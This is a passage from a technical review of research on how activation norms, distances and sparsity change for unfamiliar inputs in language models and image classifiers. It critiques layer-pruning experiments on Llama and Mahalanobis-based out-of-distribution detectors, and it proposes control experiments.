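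The paper's own measurements suggest this concern is real. In an appendix, Sharma and colleagues compare benchmarks on Llama 3.1 8B without the mathematics fine-tuning and find clearly different distances. For example, the mean distance was much lower for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, than for BIG-Bench, a mixed collection of tasks. They suggest that each task has its own adapted geometry, and they fine-tuned the later models partly to obtain a known reference. But if the MATH500 and MMLU profiles already differ in the original Llama model, the gap between them can't be evidence of a departure from what the model learned in fine-tuning. Running the same 400 prompts through the original model would show whether they do.

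The paper is also unclear about which questions produced the 36.7%. The text describes the test as full MMLU, which covers subjects from religion to computer science, but the results table labels it MMLU Math. If the table is right, both tests are mathematical and the shift is mostly in format. The paper is inconsistent about the deleted layers too. A figure caption lists the five given above, while one appendix replaces layer 21 with layer 19 and another refers to six layers.

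Another useful control would be to delete five layers whose deletion doesn't improve accuracy, because deleting any five layers in the second half of the network might shorten the residual stream and reduce the MMLU distances. Sharma and colleagues tested causation by rescaling, inverting and replacing the transformations of individual layers, but those tests don't show how much of the contraction in the profile would occur whichever layers were deleted.

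### Other experiments with deleted layers

No independent replication of these profile measurements appears to have been published by October 2026. Related experiments show that language models often tolerate changes to their layers, though the changes that help vary. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) tested Qwen3-8B on six subjects from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Skipping blocks of layers after layer 25 made little difference, while running layers 18 to 22 twice improved accuracy. *Skip a Layer or Loop It?* (2026) generalises older layer-skipping methods by allowing any layer to be skipped and some to be repeated, chosen separately for each input. If repeating layers can also help, an accuracy gain from changing the layers isn't by itself evidence that the full model added too much.

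The earlier TALE results may conflict with the claim that pruning helps only on OOD data. Naim and colleagues report further gains when TALE is combined with fine-tuning. If they tested those models on the tasks used for fine-tuning, the gains were on ID data.

Gains on multiple-choice questions may not carry over to longer answers either. In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026), pruned models given extra training regained up to 90% of their original performance on classification tasks but much less on tasks that required written reasoning. One model still had trouble with simple arithmetic after nearly 100 billion tokens of this training. These results concern pruning for compression, which doesn't select layers to improve a particular task. Naim and colleagues did find gains on mathematics problems, including when they scored the generated answers. But Sharma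 and colleagues' OOD tests for language models consist of multiple-choice and yes/no questions.

### Sparser activations on harder questions

Other researchers have measured how language models represent difficult or unfamiliar text, using quantities other than distance. Jin, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation*, measured sparsity, which is high when a few entries account for most of an activation. Their main measure is

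top-k energy = (sum of squares of the largest k% of entries) / (sum of squares of all entries)

The top-k energy of the largest 25% of entries is 25% for (2, 2, 2, 2) and 100% for (4, 0, 0, 0). The norm doesn't capture this difference because it is 4 for both vectors.

Jin and colleagues found that harder inputs made the last token's activation at the final layer sparser. In Qwen2.5-7B, sparsity rose across the five difficulty levels of MATH500, with a correlation above 0.89. It also rose in a smaller Qwen model when they added wrong options to multiple-choice questions, and when the context contradicted what the model had learned. The effect is noisy for individual questions, as they acknowledge. Extra options also make a prompt longer, and a longer context alone made activations sparser in another of their tests, so length may account for part of the effect.

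A model may have seen many hard problems in training, so a difficult input isn't necessarily an unfamiliar one. Jin and colleagues therefore trained transformers on an artificial set of facts and logical rules, which let them control which combinations were new. In the largest model, at the last checkpoint in their comparison, the top 5% of entries accounted for 29.6% of the squared norm for memorised facts, 29.8% for new ID combinations and 30.1% for OOD ones. Accuracy on the three sets was 81%, 63% and 38%, respectively.

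The difference is in the direction the hypothesis predicts, but it is small. Over a training run of the same model, the share on a fixed set of training examples rose from 27.5% to about 31.8% and fell back to 27.8%. The stage of training therefore affected sparsity far more than familiarity did. Smaller models showed no clear trend.

In long prompts, sparsity hardly differed in the intermediate layers and the gap appeared in the final layers, but the Llama distance profiles separated after layer 14 of 32. A sparsity measure could miss a change in those middle layers that increased activation norms or moved activations apart without concentrating them in fewer entries.

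### Slightly lower norms for novel combinations

Korun (2026) compared activation norms in GPT-2 small, an early language model with 124 million parameters, in *From Prerequisites to Predictions*. He wrote three groups of 15 prompts. The first group contained vague openings such as "The". The second contained ambiguous sentences, such as one about a bat that could be an animal or sports equipment. The third combined technical terms that the model had almost certainly never seen together. The model continued each prompt for 60 tokens, and Korun recorded the norm of the final-layer activation that produced each token.

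The mean norm was 245.8 for the vague prompts, 243.6 for the ambiguous ones and 237.3 for the novel combinations. The mean for the novel combinations was 3.5% lower than for the vague prompts and 2.6% lower than for the ambiguous ones. Korun repeated the experiment 20 times with different random choices of words, and the novel combinations had the lowest norm in 19 of the runs. The difference was statistically significant in at most four runs.

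These runs all used the same 45 prompts. Agreement in 19 of 20 runs shows that the result doesn't depend on the random choice of words, but another 15 novel prompts might still give a different result. Korun treats the prompt as the unit of analysis because the 60 tokens after a prompt are not independent. Counting them as independent inflated the apparent significance by a factor of 4 to 16.

The effect reversed when Korun looked up the input embedding of each generated word, the fixed vector that represents the word before the first layer. Words generated after novel combinations had embeddings with slightly higher norms, averaging 3.22 against 3.11 for the other groups. He attributes this to rarer words, whose embeddings tend to have higher norms. The same prompts can therefore produce higher norms at the input and lower norms at the output.

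### Languages with little training data

Meyer and Buys (2026), in *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations*, compared 30 languages in nine open models. They used the amount of web text in each language as a proxy for how much of it the models had seen. At each layer, they averaged the cosine similarity of 1,000 random pairs of tokens from a set of translated sentences.

In the final layer, tokens from languages with less data pointed in more similar directions in all nine models. The rank correlation between the amount of data and cosine similarity was −0.95 in Llama 3.1 8B but −0.25 in Gemma 3 12B. The correlation was positive in some earlier Gemma layers, reaching +0.80 a quarter of the way through Gemma 3 4B. Meyer and Buys note that Gemma normalises activations both before and after each sublayer, which may affect the angles between them.

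Languages differ in script and tokens as well as in familiarity. Amharic was an outlier in the study, probably because it was the only language not written in the Latin alphabet, and it shared no tokens with the others.

They then trained the models further on African languages, with and without a penalty for high cosine similarity. The penalty lowered final-layer similarity much more than further training alone did, but it barely improved accuracy, even though high similarity may accompany poor performance in these languages. In Llama 3.1 8B, the final-layer cosine fell by 0.020 without the penalty and by 0.202 with it, while average accuracy was 25.0% without it and 25.1% with it. In Qwen3 8B, the cosine fell by 0.004 without the penalty and by 0.691 with it, and accuracy rose by 0.1 points. The largest average gain from the penalty was 0.4 points.

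### Why the signs differ

Larger distances, higher cosine similarity and greater sparsity may sound contradictory, but a single change can produce all three. Consider a pair of familiar activations and a pair of unfamiliar ones:

| | Familiar | Unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | (3, 3), (3, −3) | (12, 4), (12, −4) |
| Norm of each | 4.2 | 12.6 |
| Distance between them | 6 | 8 |
| Cosine | 0 | 0.8 |
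| Share of squared norm in the largest entry | 50% | 90% |

Activations for unfamiliar inputs point in more similar directions, but their norms are so much larger that the distance between them still grows. Korun's lower norms would be inconsistent with the pattern in this table, because if two activations have equal norms, and those norms fall while the cosine rises, the distance between them must also fall.

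The studies measured different tokens in different models, so their results don't contradict each other. Sharma and colleagues compared the last token with earlier tokens of the same prompt, while Meyer and Buys compared random tokens from a collection of sentences. Jin and colleagues used the last token of the prompt, and Korun used tokens that the model had generated. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) shows how much the choice of token can matter. In Llama and Qwen models, the first token has its own distribution of norms, and norms vary much more across tokens from all positions than across last tokens alone. Last-token norms also vary far more in Gemma models than in Llama or Qwen models.

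The explanation for small norms in image classifiers doesn't transfer directly to transformers. It relies on each layer discarding part of an unfamiliar activation, but a transformer layer leaves the residual stream in place and adds an update to it. If unfamiliar inputs produce weaker updates, their norms may be lower than those of familiar inputs. But some layers cancel what earlier layers wrote, and if an unfamiliar input doesn't trigger the cancellation, its norm may be higher.

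Training also pushes image classifiers to produce longer activations for familiar inputs, because longer activations give higher class scores. Most current language models normalise the final activation before computing scores, which removes that pressure. Familiar text therefore doesn't need to have a larger norm than unfamiliar text, and which of the two has the larger norm can depend on the data. In Sharma and colleagues' regression tests, the same architecture produced unusually large distances for one pair of ranges and unusually small ones when they swapped the ranges.

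## Whether distorted distances cause the errors

Unusual distances and errors could occur together without one causing the other. For example, a layer that adds misleading information to the residual stream would change the distances and also make the answer worse. Sharma and colleagues argue that the distances are part of the cause. Their argument has three premises:

1. A shift in the inputs distorts the model's distance profile.
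2. Certain layers amplify the distortion.
3. Undoing what those layers do restores accuracy.

The profiles of the small transformers support the claim about distortion, because these models' training range is known exactly. The Llama profiles are weaker evidence, since the two sets of prompts also differ in length and format. The claims about amplification and restoration rest on experiments with single layers of the mathematics-tuned Llama model.

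### Approximating a layer with a matrix

To study one layer, Sharma and colleagues recorded the activation x_i that entered it at each token and the activation y_i that left it. They then fitted a matrix, which they call a linear surrogate:

W = the matrix that minimises Σ ‖W x_i − y_i‖²

A transformer layer isn't linear, so W only approximates what the layer does to a particular set of prompts. A different set gives a different W for the same layer.

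If a layer changed nothing, W would be the identity matrix I, so W − I describes the layer's update. The singular values σ₁, σ₂, … of W − I measure how strongly the update responds to inputs along different directions, with σ₁ the largest. The stable rank measures roughly how many of those directions matter:

stable rank = (σ₁² + σ₂² + …) / σ₁²

The numerator is the squared Frobenius norm, the sum of the squared entries of W − I. Four singular values of 3 give a stable rank of 4, while values of 3, 1, 1 and 1 give 12/9, or about 1.3.

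Suppose W multiplies the first coordinate by 9 and leaves the second unchanged. Then W − I has a single nonzero singular value, 8, so its stable rank is 1. The gain is 9 for the input (1, 0) but 1 for (0, 1). A layer with fixed weights can therefore leave the norms of familiar inputs almost unchanged but greatly increase those of unfamiliar inputs that point in the direction it stretches.

### TALE keeps the strongest amplifier

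Sharma and colleagues fitted surrogates on MMLU's mathematics questions, which they treat as close to the fine-tuning data, and on its religion questions, which they treat as far from it.

| Layer | Questions | Removed by TALE? | Median gain | Range of gains | Stable rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Mathematics | No | 1.22 | 1.00 to 1.40 | 33.9 |
| 3 | Religion | No | 8.49 | 1 to over 600 | 1.02 |
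| 8 | Mathematics | No | 0.99 | 0.93 to 1.06 | 105.6 |
| 21 | Mathematics | Yes | 1.08 | 1.00 to 1.14 | 125.9 |
| 25 | Religion | Yes | 1.09 | 0.95 to 1.30 | 1.11 |

Layer 3 closely fits the description of a distribution-dependent amplifier, but TALE doesn't remove it. The layers TALE removes have median gains of only 1.08 and 1.09. Layer 3 may be so essential that deleting it would reduce accuracy even if its amplification does some harm. If so, we can't choose which layers to delete by how strongly they amplify.

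Layer 3 is also the only layer in the table with results for both kinds of question, so we don't know whether layer 21 or layer 25 behaves differently on unfamiliar inputs, as the argument requires the removed layers to do. The stable rank is near 1 in both religion rows and above 30 in all three mathematics rows, so the low ranks may be due more to the religion prompts than to particular layers.

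Small gains could still compound, since five layers with a gain of 1.08 each would together lengthen an activation by 47%. Sharma and colleagues point out that layer 21 lengthened nearly every token, whereas layer 8 shortened about as many as it lengthened. They suggest that layers like 21 widen the gap between OOD and ID activations, but leave open whether the other removed layers do the same.

But layers in these models normally lengthen activations. *Prune&Comp* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured how much each layer of Llama 3 8B and Llama 2 7B increased the average size of the activations on ordinary text. Every layer increased it, and the largest increase, in the early layers, exceeded 70%. If lengthening activations were enough to make a layer harmful, most of a model's layers would count as harmful.

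The paper's formal definition has a similar problem. It counts a layer as amplifying the mismatch if the difference between OOD and ID statistics is larger after the layer than before it. A layer that increased all distances by the same 8% would therefore count as an amplifier.

### Could a few enormous tokens explain layer 3?

A gain of over 600 is reminiscent of massive activations, the enormous entries that appear on a few tokens. They might explain layer 3's results on religion questions, but Sharma and colleagues don't test this hypothesis.

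The fit minimises squared errors, so one token with a huge output can dominate it. Suppose 20 ordinary tokens pass through a layer unchanged, half with the activation (0.01, 1) and half with (−0.01, 1). One special token enters as (1, 0) and leaves as (1000, 0). The best W multiplies the first coordinate by about 998 and keeps the second unchanged, so W − I has a stable rank of 1. Under this W, the ordinary tokens would leave as roughly (±10, 1), a gain of about 10, although their actual gain is 1.

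*TAPIOCA* defines gain as ‖y‖/‖x‖, where y is the actual output, but its figure for layer 3 plots ‖Wx‖/‖x‖, the gain predicted by the fitted matrix W. The median of 8.49 could therefore be an artefact of the fit, and most tokens may grow much less.

Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, prove a related result about the activations themselves. They stack a prompt's activations into a matrix, with one row per token. If M is the squared norm of the first token and R is the sum of the other squared norms, the largest singular value of this matrix satisfies

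σ₁² ≥ M + αR

where α, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the other tokens align with the first. For a first token of norm 3,000 and 19 others of norm 20, a single direction accounts for over 99.9% of the total squared norm, whatever the value of α. The theorem concerns activations, not the fitted W, but an update that creates such a token would probably push W − I towards rank one as well.

The main problem with the hypothesis is that massive activations shouldn't depend on a question's subject. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-4B on several kinds of task, with prompts from about 10 tokens to over 1,000, and found that massive activations always emerged at the same layer. If massive activations explained layer 3's gain on religion questions, we'd expect a similar gain on mathematics questions.

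The layer number doesn't match either. Shi and colleagues place the onset at layer 6 in Llama 3.1 8B and layer 7 in its instruction-tuned version, which Sharma and colleagues fine-tuned. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues place it at the first layer of the slightly older Llama 3 8B.

The two sets of prompts could still differ if the researchers prepared them differently. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) found that three Gemma models developed massive activations only when the prompt began with a special start token. *TAPIOCA* doesn't specify which tokens went into each fit. If the religion fit included the first token and the mathematics fit didn't, that difference would also explain why both religion rows have such low ranks.

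Layer 3 may also really amplify some inputs. *TWEO* (2025) attributes extreme outliers to inputs that align with a direction the weights stretch strongly. In one example, calculating the output from this alignment gave 884 for an outlier of 880. Religion questions might happen to produce such inputs at layer 3.

Reporting the actual gains and refitting W without the first token and other tokens of extreme norm would both help to decide between these explanations. Preventing the massive activations from forming would also help. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues did this in Llama 3 8B by deleting the first layer's feed-forward update to the first token, which kept that token's norm within about twice that of the others. If layer 3 still had a high gain on religion questions after a similar deletion had prevented massive activations, they would not be the explanation.

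### Undoing layer 23

To test whether a layer's distortion causes errors, Sharma and colleagues kept the layer but inserted the inverse of its surrogate after it. If the layer turns x into roughly Wx, multiplying by W⁻¹ should turn the result back into roughly x. They did this for layer 23 and measured accuracy on MMLU's high-school mathematics questions:

| Version of the model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
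| Full model | 36.0% |
| Layer 23 deleted | 37.8% |
| Layer 23 kept, followed by W⁻¹ | 37.5% |
| Layer 23 kept, followed by a random rotation | Close to 25%, the level of guessing |

The inverse recovered most of the gain from deleting the layer, but that gain was small. The test has 270 questions, so 1.8 points is about five more correct answers. Layer 23 isn't in either of the paper's printed lists of deleted layers, though an appendix mentions six deleted layers and layer 23 may be the unlisted one. The test questions are also on mathematics, which the paper treats as near ID in its amplification analysis. The strongest evidence for amplification comes from religion questions, and the paper has no inverse test on those.

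The inverse is also almost the same intervention as deletion. Write the layer's output as y = Wx + e, where e is the part that W fails to predict. Then

W⁻¹y = x + W⁻¹e

If the fit were perfect, e would be zero and the next layer would receive exactly what it receives when layer 23 is missing, so the two accuracies would match whatever the reason for the gain. The experiment suggests that the harmful part of the update is the part a single matrix can predict, since leaving in the rest lowered accuracy by only 0.3 points. But it doesn't separate the update's effect on distances from its effect on directions or from the information it adds.

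A rotation preserves every norm and distance but changes the directions that later layers rely on, so the drop to near-chance accuracy shows that correct distances are not enough. The drop also shows that not just any matrix inserted at this point would help. But the rotation leaves the distances exactly as the full model had them, so this test can't show whether the inverse worked because it corrected them.

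The reported norms suggest that there was little to correct. After each intervention, activations were between 1.04 and 1.14 times as long as the layer's input. A rotation doesn't change norms, so the ratio measured with the rotation is also layer 23's own gain. The ratio with the inverse is in the same range, so the inverse shortened activations by at most about 9%. Sharma and colleagues don't report a distance profile for the model with the inverse in place. They acknowledge that they fitted the surrogates after the fact and that each one approximates its layer only on the data used for evaluation.

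### Turning a layer down gradually

Their other intervention multiplies a layer's update by a factor α:

h_next = h + α Δ(h)

The full model has α = 1, and deleting the layer corresponds to α = 0. For one of the layers that TALE selected, accuracy on MMLU was:

| α | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 36.7% | 37.4% | 37.0% | 37.8% | 37.8% | 38.9% |

Accuracy fell by 0.4 points between α = 0.8 and α = 0.6, although Sharma and colleagues describe the increase as monotone. The fall could easily be noise, since baseline accuracy in their main results has a standard deviation of 0.5 points across random seeds. Most of the individual increases could be noise for the same reason. Half of the total gain comes from the last step, from α = 0.2 to α = 0.

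They conclude that the size of the update matters, not only whether the layer is present. This is supported by the accuracy at α = 0.2, which was 1.1 points above the baseline with the layer still running. They also argue that the gradual gain rules out ordinary redundancy, because removing a redundant layer should have an all-or-nothing effect. But a layer that added useless noise would also do less damage as α fell, even if distances were not involved.

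The paper's argument that interactions with later normalisation can't explain the gain is less convincing. If a smaller α reduces the norm of the residual stream, updates from later layers change its direction more. Rescaling one layer therefore changes the influence of later layers, as well as the distances and the information that the rescaled layer contributes.

### Other explanations for the gains

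Sharma and colleagues consider several rival explanations, including that pruning acts as regularisation, which simplifies the model and stops it from fitting noise. They found that pruning behaved similarly on noisy and clean data. It also helped on two noise-free functions from outside the training family: the bell-shaped Runge function and the Weierstrass function, which is continuous but has no defined slope at any point.

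These results rule out noise removal as the only explanation, but regularisation can also prevent extreme predictions on clean data. The largest relative gain was on the Runge function with inputs between −5 and 5, where removing eight layers cut the mean squared error from about 3.24 to 0.082. The function is close to zero over most of that range, so always predicting zero would give an error of about 0.031. The pruned model did worse than always predicting zero on every Runge test with inputs from U(−2,2) or wider, including this one. On these tests, pruning may have helped mainly by making the predictions less extreme.

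Another possibility is that the optimiser leaves some layers poorly coordinated. Adam, the usual choice, scales the update to each weight separately, while Muon adjusts a layer's whole weight matrix together. If Adam were responsible, pruning should help less after training with Muon. On lines with coefficient ranges from U(−3,3) to U(−10,10), pruning reduced the error by 9% to 18% for a Muon-trained model and by 7% to 20% for an Adam-trained one. The best layers to remove differed between the two models, but the similar reductions are fairly good evidence that the gains don't depend on Adam.

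They also tested whether the deleted layers lose information about the answer. They trained classifiers to predict the answer from each layer's activations and used the results to estimate mutual information, which measures how much the activations reveal about the answer. Several layers lowered the estimate, and deleting layers with TALE raised it at the next layer. But TALE also deleted layers that had raised the estimate, so they reject this explanation. TALE kept layer 3, which by the same standard counts against amplification as an explanation.

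The experiments don't test whether pruning repairs damage from fine-tuning. Fine-tuning taught the Llama model to write worked solutions to mathematics problems, which may have made it worse at answering four-option multiple-choice questions. Deleting a layer also removes any changes fine-tuning made to it. Those changes are in small add-on matrices, called LoRA adapters, because the original weights were frozen. Researchers could therefore switch off the adapters in the selected layers while keeping the layers. If accuracy rose as much as it does after deletion, the fine-tuned changes to those layers would be the problem.

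Fine-tuning damage can't be the general explanation, because Naim and colleagues found gains in models without this fine-tuning. The largest gains were on two sets of mathematics problems, where accuracy improved by 23% to 51% across models. But fine-tuning damage could explain part of the gain in the Llama experiment, which is the main evidence that the geometric explanation applies to language models.

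### An experiment that would isolate distance

Distances and a layer's other effects change together in all of these interventions. Researchers could separate them by multiplying every token's activation by the same number, which scales all distances but preserves directions. This gives four versions of the model to compare:

| | Layer's update kept | Layer's update removed |
|---|---|---|
| Distances as in the full model | Full model | Delete the layer, then scale activations up |
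| Distances as in the pruned model | Keep the layer, then scale activations down | Pruned model |

If distorted distances cause the errors, scaling the activations down should improve accuracy even with the layer in place. If something else in the layer's update causes them, deleting the layer should improve accuracy even when the activations are scaled back up.

Chen and colleagues ran part of this comparison on ordinary text. They deleted seven of the 32 layers of Llama 3 8B, then scaled up the activations to replace the lost magnitude. Average perplexity on three text collections rose from 8.5 to 58.4 after the deletion and fell to 37.4 with the scaling. Scale alone therefore affects how well the model works, presumably because it determines how much later updates change the stream's direction. But perplexity was still more than four times the full model's, so most of the damage came from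 something a single scale factor can't repair.

Researchers could test the geometric explanation directly by repeating this comparison on OOD questions, with a separate test set and some layers that TALE didn't select. A uniform scale factor corrects only the overall size of the distances, so changes that affect some directions more than others would need further tests.

*SHIFT-LLM* (2026) and *Ghosted Layers* (2026), two papers on compression, observe that deleting layers changes the activations that later layers receive, and they insert a linear map to approximate what is missing. A complementary test would likewise replace layer 23 with its linear surrogate W. If the linear part of the layer's update is what harms accuracy, accuracy should fall from 37.8% back to about 36.0%.

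The most direct test of whether distorted distances cause errors would be to distort them for familiar inputs. The small transformers trained on straight lines suit this test because their ID error is almost zero. Researchers could scale the activations for familiar lines until their distances matched those of unfamiliar lines, then see how much of the OOD error appeared. If the error stayed close to zero, the overall size of the distances would be an effect of the shift, and some other change in the activations would have to be causing the errors.

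## Flagging unfamiliar inputs with norms and distances

A detector for unfamiliar inputs needs only a threshold and a number that tends to differ between familiar and unfamiliar inputs, so it can work even if distorted distances never cause an error. But norms and distances also depend on other things, such as which class an image resembles, so some detectors accept a blank image as readily as an ordinary photograph.

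### From a profile to a score

A norm profile describes a set of inputs, but a single input also has a norm at each layer. Suppose held-out ID inputs have norms with mean m and standard deviation s at some layer, and a new input has norm n. A simple unfamiliarity score is

(m − n) / s

If m is 30 and s is 4, an input with norm 22 scores 2 and an input with norm 38 scores −2.

This score relies on unfamiliar inputs having small norms. In many newer classifiers, natural images of new classes have larger norms than familiar images, while noise has smaller ones. Taking the absolute value of the score would flag both, but it would miss unfamiliar inputs with ordinary norms.

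We also have to choose a layer. We could test each layer on OOD images, but the best layer for those images may not be the best for others. The 2022 paper on block selection instead cuts training images into pieces, shuffles the pieces, and chooses the block of layers with the highest ratio of the original images' norms to the shuffled images' norms. Shuffling destroys shapes but keeps colours and most textures, so the chosen block may be poor at detecting unusual textures. The ratio also ignores how much norms vary within each group. Two groups with average norms of 20 and 10 are hard to separate if each has a standard deviation of 10, but groups with averages of 12 and 10 are easy to separate if each has a standard deviation of 0.5.

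Using the norms from all layers would avoid having to choose one layer, but adding up their scores would count the same evidence many times, because an input with a large norm at one layer usually has a large norm at the next. A distance that accounts for these correlations avoids the repeated counting. Researchers usually apply such a distance to the activation itself rather than to a list of norms.

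### Distance to a class average

That distance is the Mahalanobis distance, which Lee and colleagues proposed for OOD detection in 2018. For an activation h, usually from the penultimate layer, the score is

D² = the smallest value over classes c of (h − μ_c)ᵀ S⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

Here μ_c is the average activation of class c, and S is the covariance of the training activations around their class averages. All classes share the same S. If we measure the offset h − μ_c along the principal directions of S, the formula becomes a sum:

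D² = a₁²/λ₁ + a₂²/λ₂ + …

where a_i is the offset along direction i and λ_i is the variance of the training activations along it. With variances of 4 and 0.25, an offset of (2, 0) gives a squared distance of 4/4 = 1, while (0, 2) gives 4/0.25 = 16, although both offsets have length 2.

The score therefore gives the most weight to directions along which familiar activations hardly vary. To test how much these directions matter, Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2026), in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, computed the score from only the highest-variance or only the lowest-variance directions of several vision transformers. Some models needed only a few high-variance directions to come close to their best result, but others needed most of them. One model got its best result mainly from the low-variance directions. This is consistent with the earlier point about neural collapse,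 that even a small offset stands out where familiar activations have almost no spread.

### Distance to stored activations

Unlike the Mahalanobis score, nearest-neighbour scores don't assume that each class forms a single cloud of the same shape. The version that Yiyou Sun and colleagues proposed in 2022 divides every activation by its norm and measures the distance from the new activation to its k-th nearest neighbour among the training activations. This requires storing the training activations, more than a million for ImageNet, whereas the Mahalanobis score needs only 1,000 class averages and one matrix.

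The evidence is mixed on whether nearest neighbours or Mahalanobis distance works better. Müller and Hein tested 44 ImageNet classifiers on five OOD datasets and found that Mahalanobis distance had a lower average FPR95 (42.5%) than nearest neighbours (48.9%) or softmax confidence (52.7%). Hossain, Bhuian and colleagues (2026), in *MM++*, found that nearest neighbours did better on a vision transformer (ViT-B/16), with an average AUROC of 0.888 compared with 0.873 for Mahalanobis distance.

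Nearest neighbours did much worse when Hossain and colleagues used ImageNet-LT, a version of ImageNet in which some classes have far fewer images than others, as the ID data. On OpenImage-O, which contains objects outside the ImageNet classes, the AUROC was 0.503 for nearest neighbours and 0.935 for Mahalanobis distance. This may be because of the rare classes. If a class has five stored images and k is 50, the 50th neighbour has to come from another class, so even a typical image of the rare class looks unfamiliar.

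### Shrinking an activation makes it look familiar

The Mahalanobis score has its own weakness, which Müller and Hein traced to the norm. SwinV2-B, a transformer with 87.1% accuracy on ImageNet, had an FPR95 of 58.2% on NINCO, a set of images from new classes, filtered to exclude familiar objects. A less accurate transformer (84.5%) had an FPR95 of only 31.3%. In SwinV2-B, inputs with larger norms got larger distances whether they were familiar or not.

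To see how much the norm mattered, they multiplied the OOD activations by a factor α and left the ID activations unchanged. The detector rejected every OOD image at α = 2 and accepted all of them at about α = 0.5. It still accepted all of them at α = 0, where every OOD activation was the zero vector and so contained no information about its image.

This result is surprising if we picture familiar activations as tight clusters around their class averages. But in a space with d dimensions, the average squared Mahalanobis distance between a training activation and its own class average is exactly d:

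average of (h − μ_c)ᵀ S⁻¹ (h − μ_c) = trace(S⁻¹S) = d

A typical familiar activation in SwinV2-B is at a squared distance of about 1,024, because it varies a little along each of the 1,024 dimensions and each dimension contributes about 1. The zero vector has no such variation, so its squared distance is μ_cᵀ S⁻¹ μ_c, which can easily be less than 1,024 for at least one class.

Scaling h changes its squared distance from a class average μ as follows:

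D²(αh) = α² hᵀS⁻¹h − 2α μᵀS⁻¹h + μᵀS⁻¹μ

Suppose d = 1,000 and the three products for some unfamiliar activation are 1,600, 100 and 300. If familiar activations followed a Gaussian distribution, a threshold of about 1,075 would accept 95% of them.

| α | Squared distance | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6,300 | Reject |
| 1 | 1,700 | Reject |
| 0.5 | 600 | Accept |
| 0 | 300 | Accept |

A squared distance of 300 is also unusual, since nearly all familiar activations would fall between 900 and 1,100. A detector could reject activations that are too close as well as those that are too far. This is harder with real activations, because their norms vary much more than they would under a Gaussian distribution, and the range of ordinary distances is wider.

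This weakness also affects real inputs. Noise and single-colour images tend to have small norms. Müller and Hein ran 17 tests with such synthetic images, and counted a test as failed if the detector accepted at least 10% of them. Mahalanobis distance failed 10 tests with SwinV2 and 14 with a transformer pretrained with CLIP.

### Dividing by the norm

The fix in *Mahalanobis++* is to divide every activation by its norm before computing the class averages, the covariance and the score. Multiplying an activation by α then has no effect. The number of failed tests fell to zero for both models, and results on natural images usually improved too. The table gives the FPR95 averaged over five OOD datasets:

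| Model | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ |
|---|---|---|
| SwinV2-B | 41.6% | 26.7% |
| ConvNeXtV2-B | 25.0% | 21.0% |
| DeiT3-B | 39.8% | 32.5% |
| ViT-B/16, CLIP pretraining | 43.2% | 28.1% |
| ViT-B/16, "augreg" | 25.7% | 28.3% |
| ViT-B/16, "augreg2" | 54.2% | 38.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 49.5% | 52.0% |
| Average of 44 models | 42.5% | 34.9% |

Blank images are one reason to divide activations by their norm. Another is that classes can differ in norm, which makes a shared covariance fit them poorly. Suppose one class has activations with a norm of about 10, another has activations with a norm of about 40, and both spread over the same range of angles. The second class is then four times as spread out in distance. A shared covariance is too wide for the first class, so the detector accepts unfamiliar images near it, and too narrow for the second, so the detector rejects ordinary members. Dividing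 by the norm gives both classes the same spread.

Müller and Hein's measurements support this explanation. They measured how much the variance of individual classes deviates from the shared variance, and normalisation reduced this deviation from 0.26 to 0.12 in SwinV2-B. Wrong rejections also became more evenly spread across classes. At the threshold that accepts 95% of ID images, the rejected ID images came from 634 of the 1,000 classes before normalisation and 728 after.

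Normalisation made results worse for three of the 44 models. Two of them were transformers trained with augreg, a tuned combination of data augmentation and regularisation. Their norms already varied little, and the deviation measure for the base-size model was 0.05 both before and after normalisation. Normalisation had little to correct in these models, and it removed whatever information the norm contained.

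The augreg2 model has the same architecture and started from the same pretrained weights, but was fine-tuned with a different learning rate and augmentation. It classifies slightly better, at 85.1% against 84.5%, but its norms vary strongly between and within classes. With plain Mahalanobis distance, it accepted twice as many OOD images. A detector that works on one model may therefore fail on another that differs only in fine-tuning.

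Even the improved detector misses many OOD images that resemble the training data. Its FPR95, averaged across the 44 models, was 52.9% on the two near OOD datasets and about 23% on the three far ones.

### How much of the norm to remove

Janiak and colleagues treat normalisation as a matter of degree. They replace each activation h with

h / ‖h‖^β

With β = 0 the activation stays the same, and with β = 1 its norm becomes 1. With β = 0.5, norms of 9 and 100 become 3 and 10, so differences shrink but don't disappear. Negative values of β exaggerate the differences. In tests of values from −2 to 2 on a range of vision transformers, the best value varied widely between models and between OOD datasets.

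Since OOD data may not be available, they choose β using ID data. For each β, they estimate the local intrinsic dimension, which is the number of directions the activations vary in around a typical point. They multiply this estimate by how steeply within-class variance falls from one principal direction to the next. They then plot the product against β and pick the β at the most pronounced turning point.

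The gains were small. On 12 transformers and the same five OOD datasets, FPR95 averaged 37.2% with the original activations, 36.0% with full normalisation and 35.3% with the chosen β. The chosen β beat both β = 0 and β = 1 in only seven of the 12 models, although Janiak and colleagues describe the improvement over fixed choices as consistent.

It is also unclear why the rule works. When they compared different models, a lower product went with better detection, but within a single model, the turning point they pick is often the maximum. They acknowledge that the pattern across models need not hold within one, so the product is more a rule of thumb than an explanation.

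Full normalisation reduced the FPR95 by 1.2 points here, compared with 7.6 points in Müller and Hein's larger collection. The size of the reduction depends heavily on which models are included. The 12 models here include two transformers for which normalisation raised the rate by about three points. They include none from the Swin family, and normalisation lowered the rate for SwinV2-B by about 15 points in the table above.

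Training history also affects which version of the distance works best. Relative Mahalanobis distance, which Ren and colleagues proposed in 2021, fits one more Gaussian to all the ID activations together, ignoring class, and subtracts its squared distance:

D²_relative = D²_class − D²_all

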